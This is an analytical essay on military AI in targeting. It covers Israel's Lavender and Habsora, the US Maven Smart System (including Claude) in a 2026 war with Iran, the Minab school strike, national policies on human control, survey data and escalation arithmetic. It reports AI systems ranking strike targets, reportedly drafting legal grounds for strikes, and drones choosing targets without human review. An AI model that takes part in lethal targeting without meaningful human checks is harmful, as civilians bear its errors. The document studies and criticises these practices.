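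The two accounts contradict each other on how the army approved strikes. A fixed allowance of 15 civilian deaths for every junior operative is incompatible with individual assessment, and a 20-second look is hardly an independent examination. The accounts differ less on what Lavender is, since a database that cross-references intelligence about suspects could also hold a score for each of them. *Expedient or Reckless* (Opinio Juris, 2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

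The two accounts may conflict partly because the IDF was describing its directives, while the officers were describing what happened on their shifts. An army can require independent checks in writing but leave its officers no time to make them. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected would do much to settle the matter, but the IDF's statement included neither.

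*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI about nine months into the war, makes the similar point that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them. Its author had at first argued that Habsora played a fairly limited role in targeting, but the Lavender reporting challenged many of the assumptions behind that view. The article concludes that Israel's use of AI had been more about speed than accuracy.

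Later work has supported some of the concerns but has not confirmed the most damaging numbers. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding does not establish whether officers spent 20 seconds on each name.

*How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites an August 2025 Guardian report in which the military's own data indicated that 83 per cent of those killed in Gaza were civilians. Even if the figure is correct, it can't show how many of them died because of a machine's recommendation, since it covers the whole war. Yuval Abraham, one of the two reporters, also wrote the Lavender investigation, but this time the figures came from the military.

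Israel is known to have used software to help find targets in Gaza, but how much that software influenced the approval of strikes is disputed. Outsiders usually can't tell what part AI played in the bombing of a particular house, because they can't trace the strike back to an entry in Lavender or Habsora.

### The Maven Smart System in the war with Iran

The American counterpart began in 2017 as Project Maven, which used AI to sort through drone video. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main partner. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains the current product, a map-based program that covers most of the steps from sensor to strike.

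In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, took in data from 179 sources. Image-recognition software finds possible targets in satellite or drone pictures and draws a yellow box around each one. The user clicks on a target to see which aircraft or missiles could hit it, compared by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

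In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but the size of a staff doesn't show how often it is wrong. Many of those 2,000 people presumably spent their days copying data between screens, but some might have recognised a building that should not have been on the target list.

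American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. That is about one every 86 seconds, a rate CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, puts the total at 5,500 by 11 March. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

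These figures count strikes rather than decisions, and they depend on the supply of aircraft and missiles as well as on software. The United States had spent decades planning for a war with Iran and drawing up targets. According to the IDF, the United States and Israel had also spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the attack. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment on Maven's performance, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the pace was due to it. Maven's effect may have been greater after the first day. Klare writes that once a target had been hit, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

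A person formally approved the targets on these lists. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. He also said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days. The tools save time on processing data, but the officers who approve the results read no faster than before.

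The Israeli and American cases also overlap. Five people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Israel was using Maven too, and much of the target list came from Israeli intelligence. By 11 March Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets in Iran.

### What the language models did

Maven's older AI recognises objects in pictures, and language models were added later. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Claude had powered all of Maven's language functions up to that point, because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed list language tools that let users ask questions about uploaded documents, work with assistants that have access to military information, and build new functions without writing code.

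Accounts of how the military used these tools against Iran are less precise. Two people told The Washington Post that combining Maven and Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Klare writes that commanders could ask the combined system for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by importance. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted in a book by Katrina Manson, credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. These figures are weak evidence because they are round numbers from an anonymous official, particularly one whose agency helped run the programme.

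Another reported function may matter more for oversight. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Guardian report that Palantir's system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If that is right, the same system could supply both the target and the legal argument for attacking it, and a lawyer with little time would be reviewing an argument the software had already produced.

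Giorgos Verdi, of the European Council on Foreign Relations, described a smaller role for Claude in Iran. He told Desmarais, in *AI on the battlefield*, that it probably did "more mundane tasks", such as collecting or analysing satellite images. The accounts differ less than they seem to, since a routine description of a satellite image can determine whether a building stays on the target list. No public record shows which targets a language model suggested, ranked or described.

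Anthropic's conditions prohibited the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans, but did not rule out using it to propose targets to an officer.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, Egypt Independent reported.

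The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by early 2016, according to an analysis of satellite pictures by The Washington Post and outside experts, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. According to Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon's internal investigation, summarised in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff had used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. This is odd, because NDTV also describes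 commercial satellite pictures in which a football pitch and play markings were visible by 2018.

No later check caught the error. Diplomatic talks had just collapsed and the administration wanted an overwhelming opening strike, so staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Intelligence officers, image specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site, and confidence that it was military stayed high. But they all relied on the same record, so their reviews did little to test it.

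Central Command's civilian-harm team, whose job was to look for civilians, had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that the Trump administration had ended the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme in 2025, lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force, and broadened the categories of target. The programme had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. Of the missing checks, this mapping was probably the most likely to have identified a school.

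People have disagreed about AI's part in the strike from the start. In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed "human error in wartime". A former senior official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Küsters and Conradie wrote in April that it seemed "increasingly certain" that Claude, working within Maven, had identified the school as a target. Later accounts of the Pentagon's investigation don't support this, because the false classification was years old and came from the military's own database.

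The investigation did find a role for AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, another summary of the Bloomberg report, says that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

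It is therefore well documented that planners used Maven to prepare the attack and that investigators blamed overreliance on it. Palantir disputes that the software was at fault, and it is not known whether Claude ever handled the school's entry. The Pentagon has not published its report, although officials told Bloomberg in October that it had been nearly complete for months.

Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, argues that the problem was the Pentagon's deeply flawed process for choosing targets, rather than its use of AI. That is largely right, but the process and the AI are hard to separate. If staff skip a check because they assume the software has made it, the software contributed to the mistake even though it worked as intended. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told The Washington Post that he had warned since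 then that "feeding current and accurate data into your model is your biggest challenge".

A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two February strikes, one in Minab and one in Lamerd. The weapon used in Lamerd scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area, killing 22 people. It is unknown whether AI played any part in that strike.

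### Whether the tolerance lay in the software or in the rules

The figures reported for Lavender can be used to compare the software's errors with the harm the rules allowed. If the army strikes 100 alleged junior operatives at home and may kill up to 15 civilians each time, the rule allows up to 1,500 deaths besides the targets. If Lavender is right nine times out of ten, about ten of the 100 men are wrongly marked. With perfect software, the army would not attack those ten men or the up to 150 civilians around them, but it could still kill up to 1,350 civilians under its own rule.

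These figures are upper limits, not a count of the dead, and the IDF denies that any such allowance existed. But if +972's sources are right, most of the risk Israel accepted came from rules that people set. By their account, the army knew the software's error rate and accepted it, chose not to require officers to check for errors, and separately accepted far more civilian deaths than the errors alone would have caused.

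The failure at Minab was different. The reviewers apparently believed they were looking at a military site, and there is no sign that anyone decided the children's deaths were acceptable. Instead, the military accepted risk by requiring so little checking. An outdated record could pass several reviews when staff had days to approve more than 1,000 targets and only one person was left to look for civilian harm. Better data would have prevented this strike, but under the policy that +972 described, civilians would die even if everything on the officer's screen were correct.

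This compares a reported policy with a single strike. The limit on civilian deaths that American commanders worked under in Iran does not appear to be public, and it might have been permissive too.

The software still matters because it multiplies the harm the rules allow. A limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike permits up to 150 deaths if analysts find ten targets and up to 15,000 if a program finds 1,000. Errors multiply too. If two per cent of the entries in a database are out of date, a staff that approves 50 targets a week will hit about one wrong site and may learn of the mistake before choosing the next 50, while a staff that approves 1,000 a week will hit about 20 before anyone has inspected the damage from the first strike.

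### The gap in American policy

Directive 3000.09 would not have required a senior review of Maven, because it covers only weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not extend to systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. The directive requires senior approval for a drone that chooses by itself which tank to attack, but not for software that helps choose 1,000 targets in a day, some of them buildings with people inside.

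Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame the assumption that a decision-support system leaves human judgement intact because a person gives the order. The law of war and ordinary target vetting still apply, but the directive's testing requirements cover only weapons. Whether Maven gets comparable testing depends on other rules and on the people who run it.

They want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that one named person in the chain of command is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would carefully review each such target at every stage, the system would keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would examine the software as a "means or method of warfare".

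At Minab, a named officer and a full record would have made it easier to find out who had relied on the old classification. More human review might not have saved the school, since several people had already reviewed the site and believed the database. Testing Maven on former military sites that had since become schools and clinics might have done more. It would have shown whether Maven flagged such sites, as Central Command's staff later assumed it did.

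## Why militaries differ in the risk they accept

After Minab, investigators could at least work out which database was wrong. For most other militaries, outsiders can't find out who checks a target or who may skip the check. The six militaries compare as follows on the four signs of risk absorption. "Policy" means a written rule or an official statement, and "practice" means what observers have seen or reports describe.

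| Military | What machines may do | Who may waive checks | Testing and review time | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy: select and attack targets, in many cases only after senior approval | Policy: deputy secretary of defense, for the senior review | Policy: realistic tests of weapons. Practice: days to review over 1,000 targets in Iran | Practice: an inquiry into Minab, still unpublished |
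| China | Policy: mainly advise, while commanders keep the final decision. Practice: unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Russia | Practice: some drones apparently pick their own targets | Unknown | Practice: trials in combat, and no review after launch if a drone has no radio link | Practice: flights continued after three civilians died |
| Ukraine | Policy: a person verifies the target. Practice: software guides the last metres and reportedly sometimes picks targets | Unknown | Policy: legal and ethical review of new products. Practice: one button press for a gun turret | Unknown |
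| Israel | Policy: software supplies intelligence and people decide. Practice, disputed: it marks people and buildings for attack | Unknown | Policy: an independent check of each target. Practice, disputed: about 20 seconds a name | Unknown |
| European NATO members | Policy: in Britain and Germany, human involvement depends on the context | Unknown for most members | Policy: British rules cover every defence AI project. Practice: unknown | Practice: Britain lacks adequate means of investigating civilian harm |

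More is known about the United States largely because it publishes more, which also makes its failures easier to see. Where China's or Russia's rules are unknown, they may be stricter than the American ones or may not exist.

### European rules during rearmament

European governments wrote most of their rules on human control before they began to rearm in earnest. Britain went furthest in 2017, when it declared that people would always control its weapons, according to ZDNet's *UK bans fully autonomous weapons after Elon Musk letter*. Its more flexible 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets but, like the American phrase about human judgment, does not specify how much.

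In 2024 Britain told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. But it defined such weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. A missile that finds its own target might not count as fully autonomous if ministers consider an officer's choice of the area and moment of launch to be enough human involvement.

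Al Carns, then armed forces minister, used that flexibility in May 2026. He said there must be a human in the loop, but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because adversaries would not care about having one. Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. Carns said his view fitted existing policy and noted that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. In December another minister, Luke Pollard, restated the 2022 wording in Parliament, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. So the formal rule has survived, although in February the government began reviewing how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous systems.

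British spending has changed more than the rule has. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons and cut the time between detection and attack from hours to minutes. The UK government's defence investment plan sets aside £1.8 billion for it, according to the *DIP Four Page Summary*. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Ministry of Defence also named 26 companies to develop decision software for Asgard, the army's targeting programme.

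Britain's safeguards are broader than those of the United States in one respect. US Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, but a British directive of November 2024 applies to every defence project that includes AI, so it should cover targeting software too. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) reports that each British command has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. It also reports that the ministry's faster purchasing model, which allows digital programmes at most three years, does not specify how these commitments apply to it.

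Britain is less prepared to deal with mistakes after they happen. *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools to track* (April 2026), a summary of a ministry review by the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the systems for tracking, investigating and responding to civilian harm were missing, disused, unsuited to modern war or too small to expand. A military that can't count its mistakes doesn't know how much risk it is accepting, whatever its policy on human involvement.

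Germany's position has moved further. Anews' *German defence minister pushes for armed drones to protect soldiers* (2022) reported that in early February 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Defence Minister Christine Lambrecht supported buying armed drones on condition that a human being, "not a computer", always made the decision. By summer 2026, her successor's ministry had a policy paper on AI that said not every use of a weapon requires human interaction, and that the degree of interaction depends on the operation. Deutschlandfunk's *Verteidigungsministerium legt Leitlinien für Nutzung Künstlicher Intelligenz in autonomen Waffensystemen vor* (2026) reported that ministry guidelines still require human control through a responsible chain of command, and that people set and validate the rules of use.

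German specialists disagree about the paper. According to Presse Augsburg's *Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen*, the technology researcher Jutta Weber objected that it leaves open where in the kill chain a person must decide, while Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr's university called it almost a textbook treatment. In an interview with Industriemagazin, *Politologe Sauer*, he argued that nobody should try to intervene by hand when nine fast missiles are approaching a frigate on the high seas. He would instead require people to understand the situation well enough to predict what the weapon will do, and to bear responsibility for using it. That standard works well for the frigate, but Weber's objection still applies to a drone that searches for targets on land, where the situation may change after launch.

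Germany signed contracts in 2026 with Helsing, Stark and Rheinmetall for weapons of this kind, loitering munitions that circle over an area before they dive at a target. A German armoured brigade in Lithuania is to receive them first, from 2027. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Bundeswehr*, the German parliament's research service concluded that it isn't enough for a soldier to define the target and launch the weapon, because it also matters whether someone can still intervene, for example if civilians enter the area. If no one can, the service considered such weapons lawful only in very limited circumstances, such as in remote deserts or on the high seas. Lithuania doesn't fit those examples, and Russian jamming could cut the link between operator and weapon there, as it does in Ukraine.

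The defence ministry replies that it uses no fully autonomous systems and keeps full human control over the AI-supported systems it does use, according to e15's *Německá armáda testuje zbraně řízené AI. Experti varují před riziky*. The dispute will probably depend on what the munitions do when they lose contact with their operators. A drone that breaks off its attack at that point would stay within the research service's limits but would be much less useful against an army with good jammers.

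France has adopted its own principles for responsible military AI, and its ministry published a report on AI in defence in 2019. It is also developing AI and cloud computing under its own control. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) connects this effort with allies' fear that Washington could cut off systems they depend on. Britain has the same worry but relies more openly on American technology. A country that fights with another's software may also take on some of the supplier's choices about acceptable error.

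### Allies with different thresholds

NATO's principles, as quoted in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The alliance has also bought the Maven Smart System. These shared principles and software do not determine how much confidence in a machine's output is required before anyone fires.

Suppose a program labels a vehicle as a missile launcher with 85 per cent confidence. An army whose rules allow an attack at 80 per cent fires, while an ally with the same data holds back because its rules require 95 per cent or a second look by an analyst. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) reports that NATO officials at Sigonella, an air station in Sicily, have acknowledged that members apply different confidence thresholds and rules. Kreps imagines an exercise in which one allied team fires on the system's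 recommendation and another waits for human review, which delays the strike, duplicates sensor coverage and wastes aircraft fuel.

In a real war, the careful ally's caution protects nobody if the other allied army destroys the vehicle anyway. If the vehicle was a fuel lorry with a civilian driver, the enemy may blame the whole alliance. For any target that several members can reach, the coalition in effect accepts as much risk as its least cautious member does.

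Kreps wants allies to agree on confidence bands, so that a high-confidence identification could permit immediate action, a medium one would need human review and a low one would need more intelligence. Each recommendation would also include a record of the time, software version, threshold and evidence. The bands would work only if a given score meant the same level of accuracy everywhere. Identifications that one program scores at 90 per cent may be right less often than those another scores at 80, particularly in weather or terrain that the first program's training data did not include. Kreps also proposes giving several units identical data in exercises and comparing their responses, which would be an inexpensive way to find such differences. Governments would then have to agree on how many wrong strikes they can accept, and few want to specify a number.

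A country can also be harmed by risk thresholds it had no part in setting. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil site hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, in which jamming disrupted the drones and they locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If so, the strike on Latvia resulted from a risk that Ukraine had accepted.

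### Five explanations

An immediate threat to survival is the most obvious reason to accept more error, and Ukraine is a good example. Goussac and Boulanin trace Ukraine's rapid adoption of AI to an existential need to replace missing tanks and artillery with cheap drones. Ukrainian units can order directly from a state-run online market with more than 1,000 products. The products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, but little is publicly known about how the review works, and the digital ministry has said that it doesn't intend to regulate AI in defence.

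Danger gives a government a strong reason to hurry, but governments can also feel hurried without it. The United States faced no such threat when Hegseth ranked delay as the greater risk. It also chose when to attack Iran, so it largely created its own rush to check targets. Ukraine, though the most endangered of the six, still has a rule that a person must verify the target.

Ukraine is also short of soldiers, so its case can't separate the effect of a shortage from the first explanation. Britain is a better test, because nobody is invading it. The House of Lords Library describes a long decline in the number of trained British troops, alongside plans for the army, navy and air force to rely more on autonomous systems. Russia doesn't fit this explanation well, since it has a much larger army than Ukraine but has apparently gone further in letting drones choose targets. A shortage of soldiers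 better explains why a military buys machines than why it lets them act unchecked, since even a gun turret that waits for an operator to press a button reduces the need for infantry.

Whether a government is elected is a poor predictor of how much error its military accepts. Russia's continued drone flights over Zaporizhzhia fit the common expectation that authoritarian governments accept more error because they have less to fear from voters. But Israel has elections and an active press, and its officers still described very permissive limits on civilian deaths, an account the army denies. China's official position is also more restrictive than American policy. How tightly a regime controls its officers is no better a predictor, because the Chinese Communist Party's distrust of its officers could lead it to delegate either less or more to machines.

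Legal and public scrutiny seems to matter in Germany. Lambrecht promised that parliament would always decide whether and when the armed forces could use armed drones, and parliament's lawyers have now questioned a weapon before the first brigade has received it. But the United States has at least as much scrutiny of military AI, from auditors, senators and reporters, and the Pentagon still cut its civilian-harm team. The difference may be timing, since Congress mostly hears about weapons decisions afterwards, while German politicians can withhold permission beforehand. Germany has not fought a war like the one in Iran, though, so nobody knows whether it would stay restrained in one.

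British experience also suggests that criticism has little effect when the critics have no veto. A House of Lords committee concluded in December 2023 that the government had not lived up to its promise of an "ambitious, safe and responsible" approach. The government replied that the ministry was already being cautious and that potential adversaries were "unlikely to be as responsible", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*.

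That reply belongs to the last explanation, fear of a rival's lead. That explanation fits the United States best. As early as 2015, American strategists presented AI as a way to stay ahead of Russia and China, and Hegseth's memorandum calls it a race. It doesn't fit Israel in Gaza, because Hamas had no comparable targeting software. Officials who use this argument rarely have to prove it. Carns predicted that adversaries would not care about a human in the loop, but Chinese military writers keep insisting that a commander must decide. They may not mean it. Either way, a government that assumes the worst will loosen its own rules, and its rival can then cite those looser rules as a reason to do the same.

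None of the five explanations covers all six militaries, and in Ukraine several of them apply at once. Threat and rivalry seem to explain fairly well how fast a military buys and fields machines, but they explain less about how many wrongful deaths it will then accept. That may depend more on who is killed. The reported Israeli limits applied to Palestinians, the Pentagon cut a team that protected foreign civilians, and the Russian drones flew into a Ukrainian city. Ukraine's wariness of drones that could attack its own infantry fits this pattern, but its reported test of an autonomous system in Crimea, among people it considers its citizens, does not.

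### Public opinion in nine countries

If voters in some countries objected to military AI much more than voters elsewhere, that could explain part of the difference between governments. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) looked for such differences using an online survey of 9,000 people that Ipsos ran in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The survey took place before the war with Iran, so the answers don't reflect the strike on Minab.

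Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three did not involve killing: finding supply routes in satellite pictures, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the three that involved killing, AI would identify targets for future air strikes, suggest attacks during combat, or run a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

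People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the fully autonomous defence system lowest. Its average rating was still at or above 4, the middle of the scale, everywhere except Britain, where it was 3.89. An autonomous weapon for attack might well have rated lower.

The survey also measured people's general views of AI, their willingness to use military force, their confidence in international rules, their trust in the major powers, and whether they rejected lethal autonomy on principle. Belief in AI's benefits was the best predictor of support for its military use. With the other factors held constant, each extra point on the seven-point benefit scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, and a more hawkish outlook with 0.17 points more. Opposition in principle to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to support for the six uses combined, although it was clearly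 associated with lower ratings for the fully autonomous weapon.

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, not less as they had expected. Support rose by 0.10 points for each point on the risk scale, so someone who rated AI's risks at 6 would on average rate military AI about 0.4 points higher than an otherwise similar person who rated them at 2.

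One reason could be that people who consider AI dangerous don't want their country to face it without AI of its own. Another is that some respondents regard AI as powerful, so they rate both its benefits and its risks highly. Respondents took the survey only once, so the results can't distinguish between these two explanations. Some people may also tend to pick high numbers whatever the question. That habit would also produce another of the survey's results, that confidence in international rules went with more support, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

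The questions about risk were about unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity, not targeting errors such as bombing the wrong building. The result therefore doesn't show that people who expect more targeting errors are more willing to accept them.

The survey also cannot show why governments decide as they do. It did not examine how officials use public opinion, and its sample leaves out Russia, Ukraine and Israel, where much of the relevant fighting has taken place. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people within the same country. Differences that small are unlikely to explain why one military requires a senior review and another flies unsupervised drones into a city. In Britain, ministers seem, if anything, to have moved against public opinion. British respondents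 were the least comfortable with the autonomous weapon, but four months later the country's armed forces minister wanted to be able to take the human out of the loop.

### A national trait or a product of the war

Tolerance for error has often changed within a few years, or even weeks, which suggests that it is not a lasting national trait. Germany went from Lambrecht's condition to the new policy paper in about four years. In 2016 the American deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, said "we will not delegate lethal authority to a machine", with an exception for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. A decade later, American targeting doctrine discusses completely autonomous systems. Israel reportedly relaxed its limits on civilian deaths within the first weeks of a war.

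Tolerance for risk also varies within a single military at the same time. The American exemption for base defence covers attacks on drones but not on people, and Ukraine allows automatic final guidance but officially does not let machines select targets. Both countries accept more machine autonomy when the target is an object or when a person has already chosen it.

National institutions change slowly. The central phrase of the American directive dates from 2012, the Communist Party's control of the PLA is older than the People's Republic, and German politicians still expect to vote before their troops use a new kind of weapon. These institutions determine who has to be persuaded when a military wants to accept more risk, but how much it accepts seems to depend mainly on the war it is fighting or expects to fight.

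It is less clear whether tolerance for risk falls again once the danger has passed. Goussac and Boulanin note that states may knowingly accept weaker governance under acute pressure, but the resulting software and buying habits can outlast the emergency and spread to countries at peace. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its military AI on battlefield data. A model trained there may suit an army that must fire quickly at anything resembling a Russian vehicle. Before British troops used it near a town in Estonia, someone would have to decide again how certain its target identifications must be.

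## How machine speed can widen a conflict, and when it does not

When two militaries face each other in a crisis, each is exposed to the errors the other accepts as well as its own. Machines could widen a conflict between them in five ways. Automatic replies from each side could trigger more from the other. A government that fears losing within minutes could strike first. People could run out of time to correct a false alarm, or could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. And leaders could take bolder risks because no soldiers are in danger.

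Most of the evidence for these dangers is reasoning rather than observation. Horowitz (2026), a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, finds it hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how algorithms will affect stability between nuclear powers in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He thinks there are logical arguments both that algorithms will increase the danger and that they will reduce it.

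### Automatic replies that feed on each other

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagined two hostile swarms of drones operating close together during a severe crisis. Sunlight glints off a surface, and the software of one swarm classifies it as the flame of a rocket. The software has a fraction of a second to react, and waiting might mean losing the whole swarm, so it is programmed to fire. The other swarm's sensors detect a real attack, and it fires back. The first swarm detects that fire, which seems to confirm its original classification. By the time officers on either side understand what is happening, both sides have lost equipment.

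This begins as accidental escalation. Altmann and Sauer argue that militaries can't test such encounters beforehand because a realistic test would need the opponent's software, which no opponent will hand over. They acknowledge that the loop can arise only when both sides have such weapons.

In commerce, programs reacting to each other have already produced results that nobody intended. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software that set prices automatically, and within weeks the two programs had raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million by responding to each other. One of the sellers eventually stepped in, and the mistake cost nothing because nobody had bought the book.

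### The flash crash of 2010

A more expensive example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). High-speed trading programs played an essential part. In simplified form, a falling price leads one program to sell, which lowers the price further and leads other programs to sell. Automatic "circuit breakers" stopped the slide by suspending high-speed trading, and the market recovered.

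Altmann and Sauer use the crash to show that fast programs can produce results nobody wanted. The crash supports that point, but the comparison with war fails when it comes to how the crash ended. Market authorities can halt every trader at once under rules that all of them have accepted, but no authority can halt the weapons of two hostile states. Either state could pause its own weapons, but it would then depend on the other to do the same, which is one reason for hotlines and advance notifications.

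Investors can buy their shares back the day after a crash, but no one could fully repair the harm from even a single nuclear explosion. In 2017 Altmann and Sauer wrote that small market crashes and interventions happened daily, so regulators had plenty of cases to learn from. Two navies, by contrast, may never see their systems interact before a real crisis.

The comparison with automated trading makes war look faster than it is, because physical weapons take time to act. An order to sell shares takes effect almost at once, but a drone has to reach its target and a launcher has to reload. Physical strikes and counterstrikes therefore can't follow one another thousands of times a minute, as automated trades can. Jamming and cyberattacks come closer to that speed.

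### How much difference the speed makes

A simple, purely illustrative calculation separates the effect of speed from the effect of the rules. Suppose each side answers the other's last action with one *g* times as large. If *g* is 1.1 and one side launches ten drones, the other launches 11, and the first then launches about 12. After *n* replies, the latest action is *g*ⁿ times the size of the first.

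Suppose also that leaders need ten minutes to find out what is happening and stop it.

| Size of each reply, compared with the last action | Time between replies | Replies in ten minutes | Size of the final reply, compared with the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 minutes | 2 | 1.21 |
| 1.1 | 10 seconds | 60 | about 300 |
| 0.9 | 10 seconds | 60 | about 0.002 |
| 1.3 from one side, 0.7 from the other | 10 seconds | 60 | about 0.06 |
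| 1.3 from one side, 0.8 from the other | 10 seconds | 60 | about 3.2 |

If each reply is 1.1 times as large as the last, two slow replies leave leaders with an exchange about a fifth larger than it was at the start. Under the same rule, sixty fast replies leave them with one about 300 times as large, if neither side runs out of weapons first. If each reply is instead 0.9 times as large as the last, the exchange dies out, and faster replies make it die out sooner. Speed therefore accelerates whatever growth or decline the response rules produce.

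How long leaders take to step in matters as much as the time between replies. If they stopped the fast exchange after five minutes instead of ten, it would have grown about 17-fold rather than 300-fold.

An exchange that dies out can still do a lot of harm. If each reply is 0.9 times the size of the one before, the actions add up to ten times the first one. At one reply every ten seconds, nearly all of that happens in the first ten minutes. At one reply every five minutes, the total after ten minutes is only 2.7 times the first action, and leaders can still prevent the rest.

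Real militaries don't follow a fixed multiplier, because they run short of ammunition and a commander can order that automatic fire may destroy incoming drones but never the ship that launched them. The kind of attack also matters, not only its size. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, draws on the strategists Thomas Schelling and Richard Smoke for the idea of salient limits, unspoken lines that both sides recognise and usually avoid crossing. For example, if both navies have so far shot only at each other's drones, one missile that kills a sailor may matter more than the loss of a hundred drones.

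### When one side is more cautious

The six militaries compared earlier would probably respond differently to the same attack. In the table, a side that answers with 1.3 times what it receives faces one that answers with 0.7 times. Each full round is then 0.91 times the size of the one before (1.3 × 0.7). The cautious side's restraint shrinks the exchange even though its opponent answers each attack with a larger one.

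This looks much worse from the cautious side's headquarters, where officers see that they always take more fire than they return. They may conclude that the enemy is about to overrun them, or that their restraint is inviting more attacks. If they then loosen their rules from 0.7 to 0.8, the product rises to 1.04 and the exchange begins to grow, even though the aggressive side has changed nothing.

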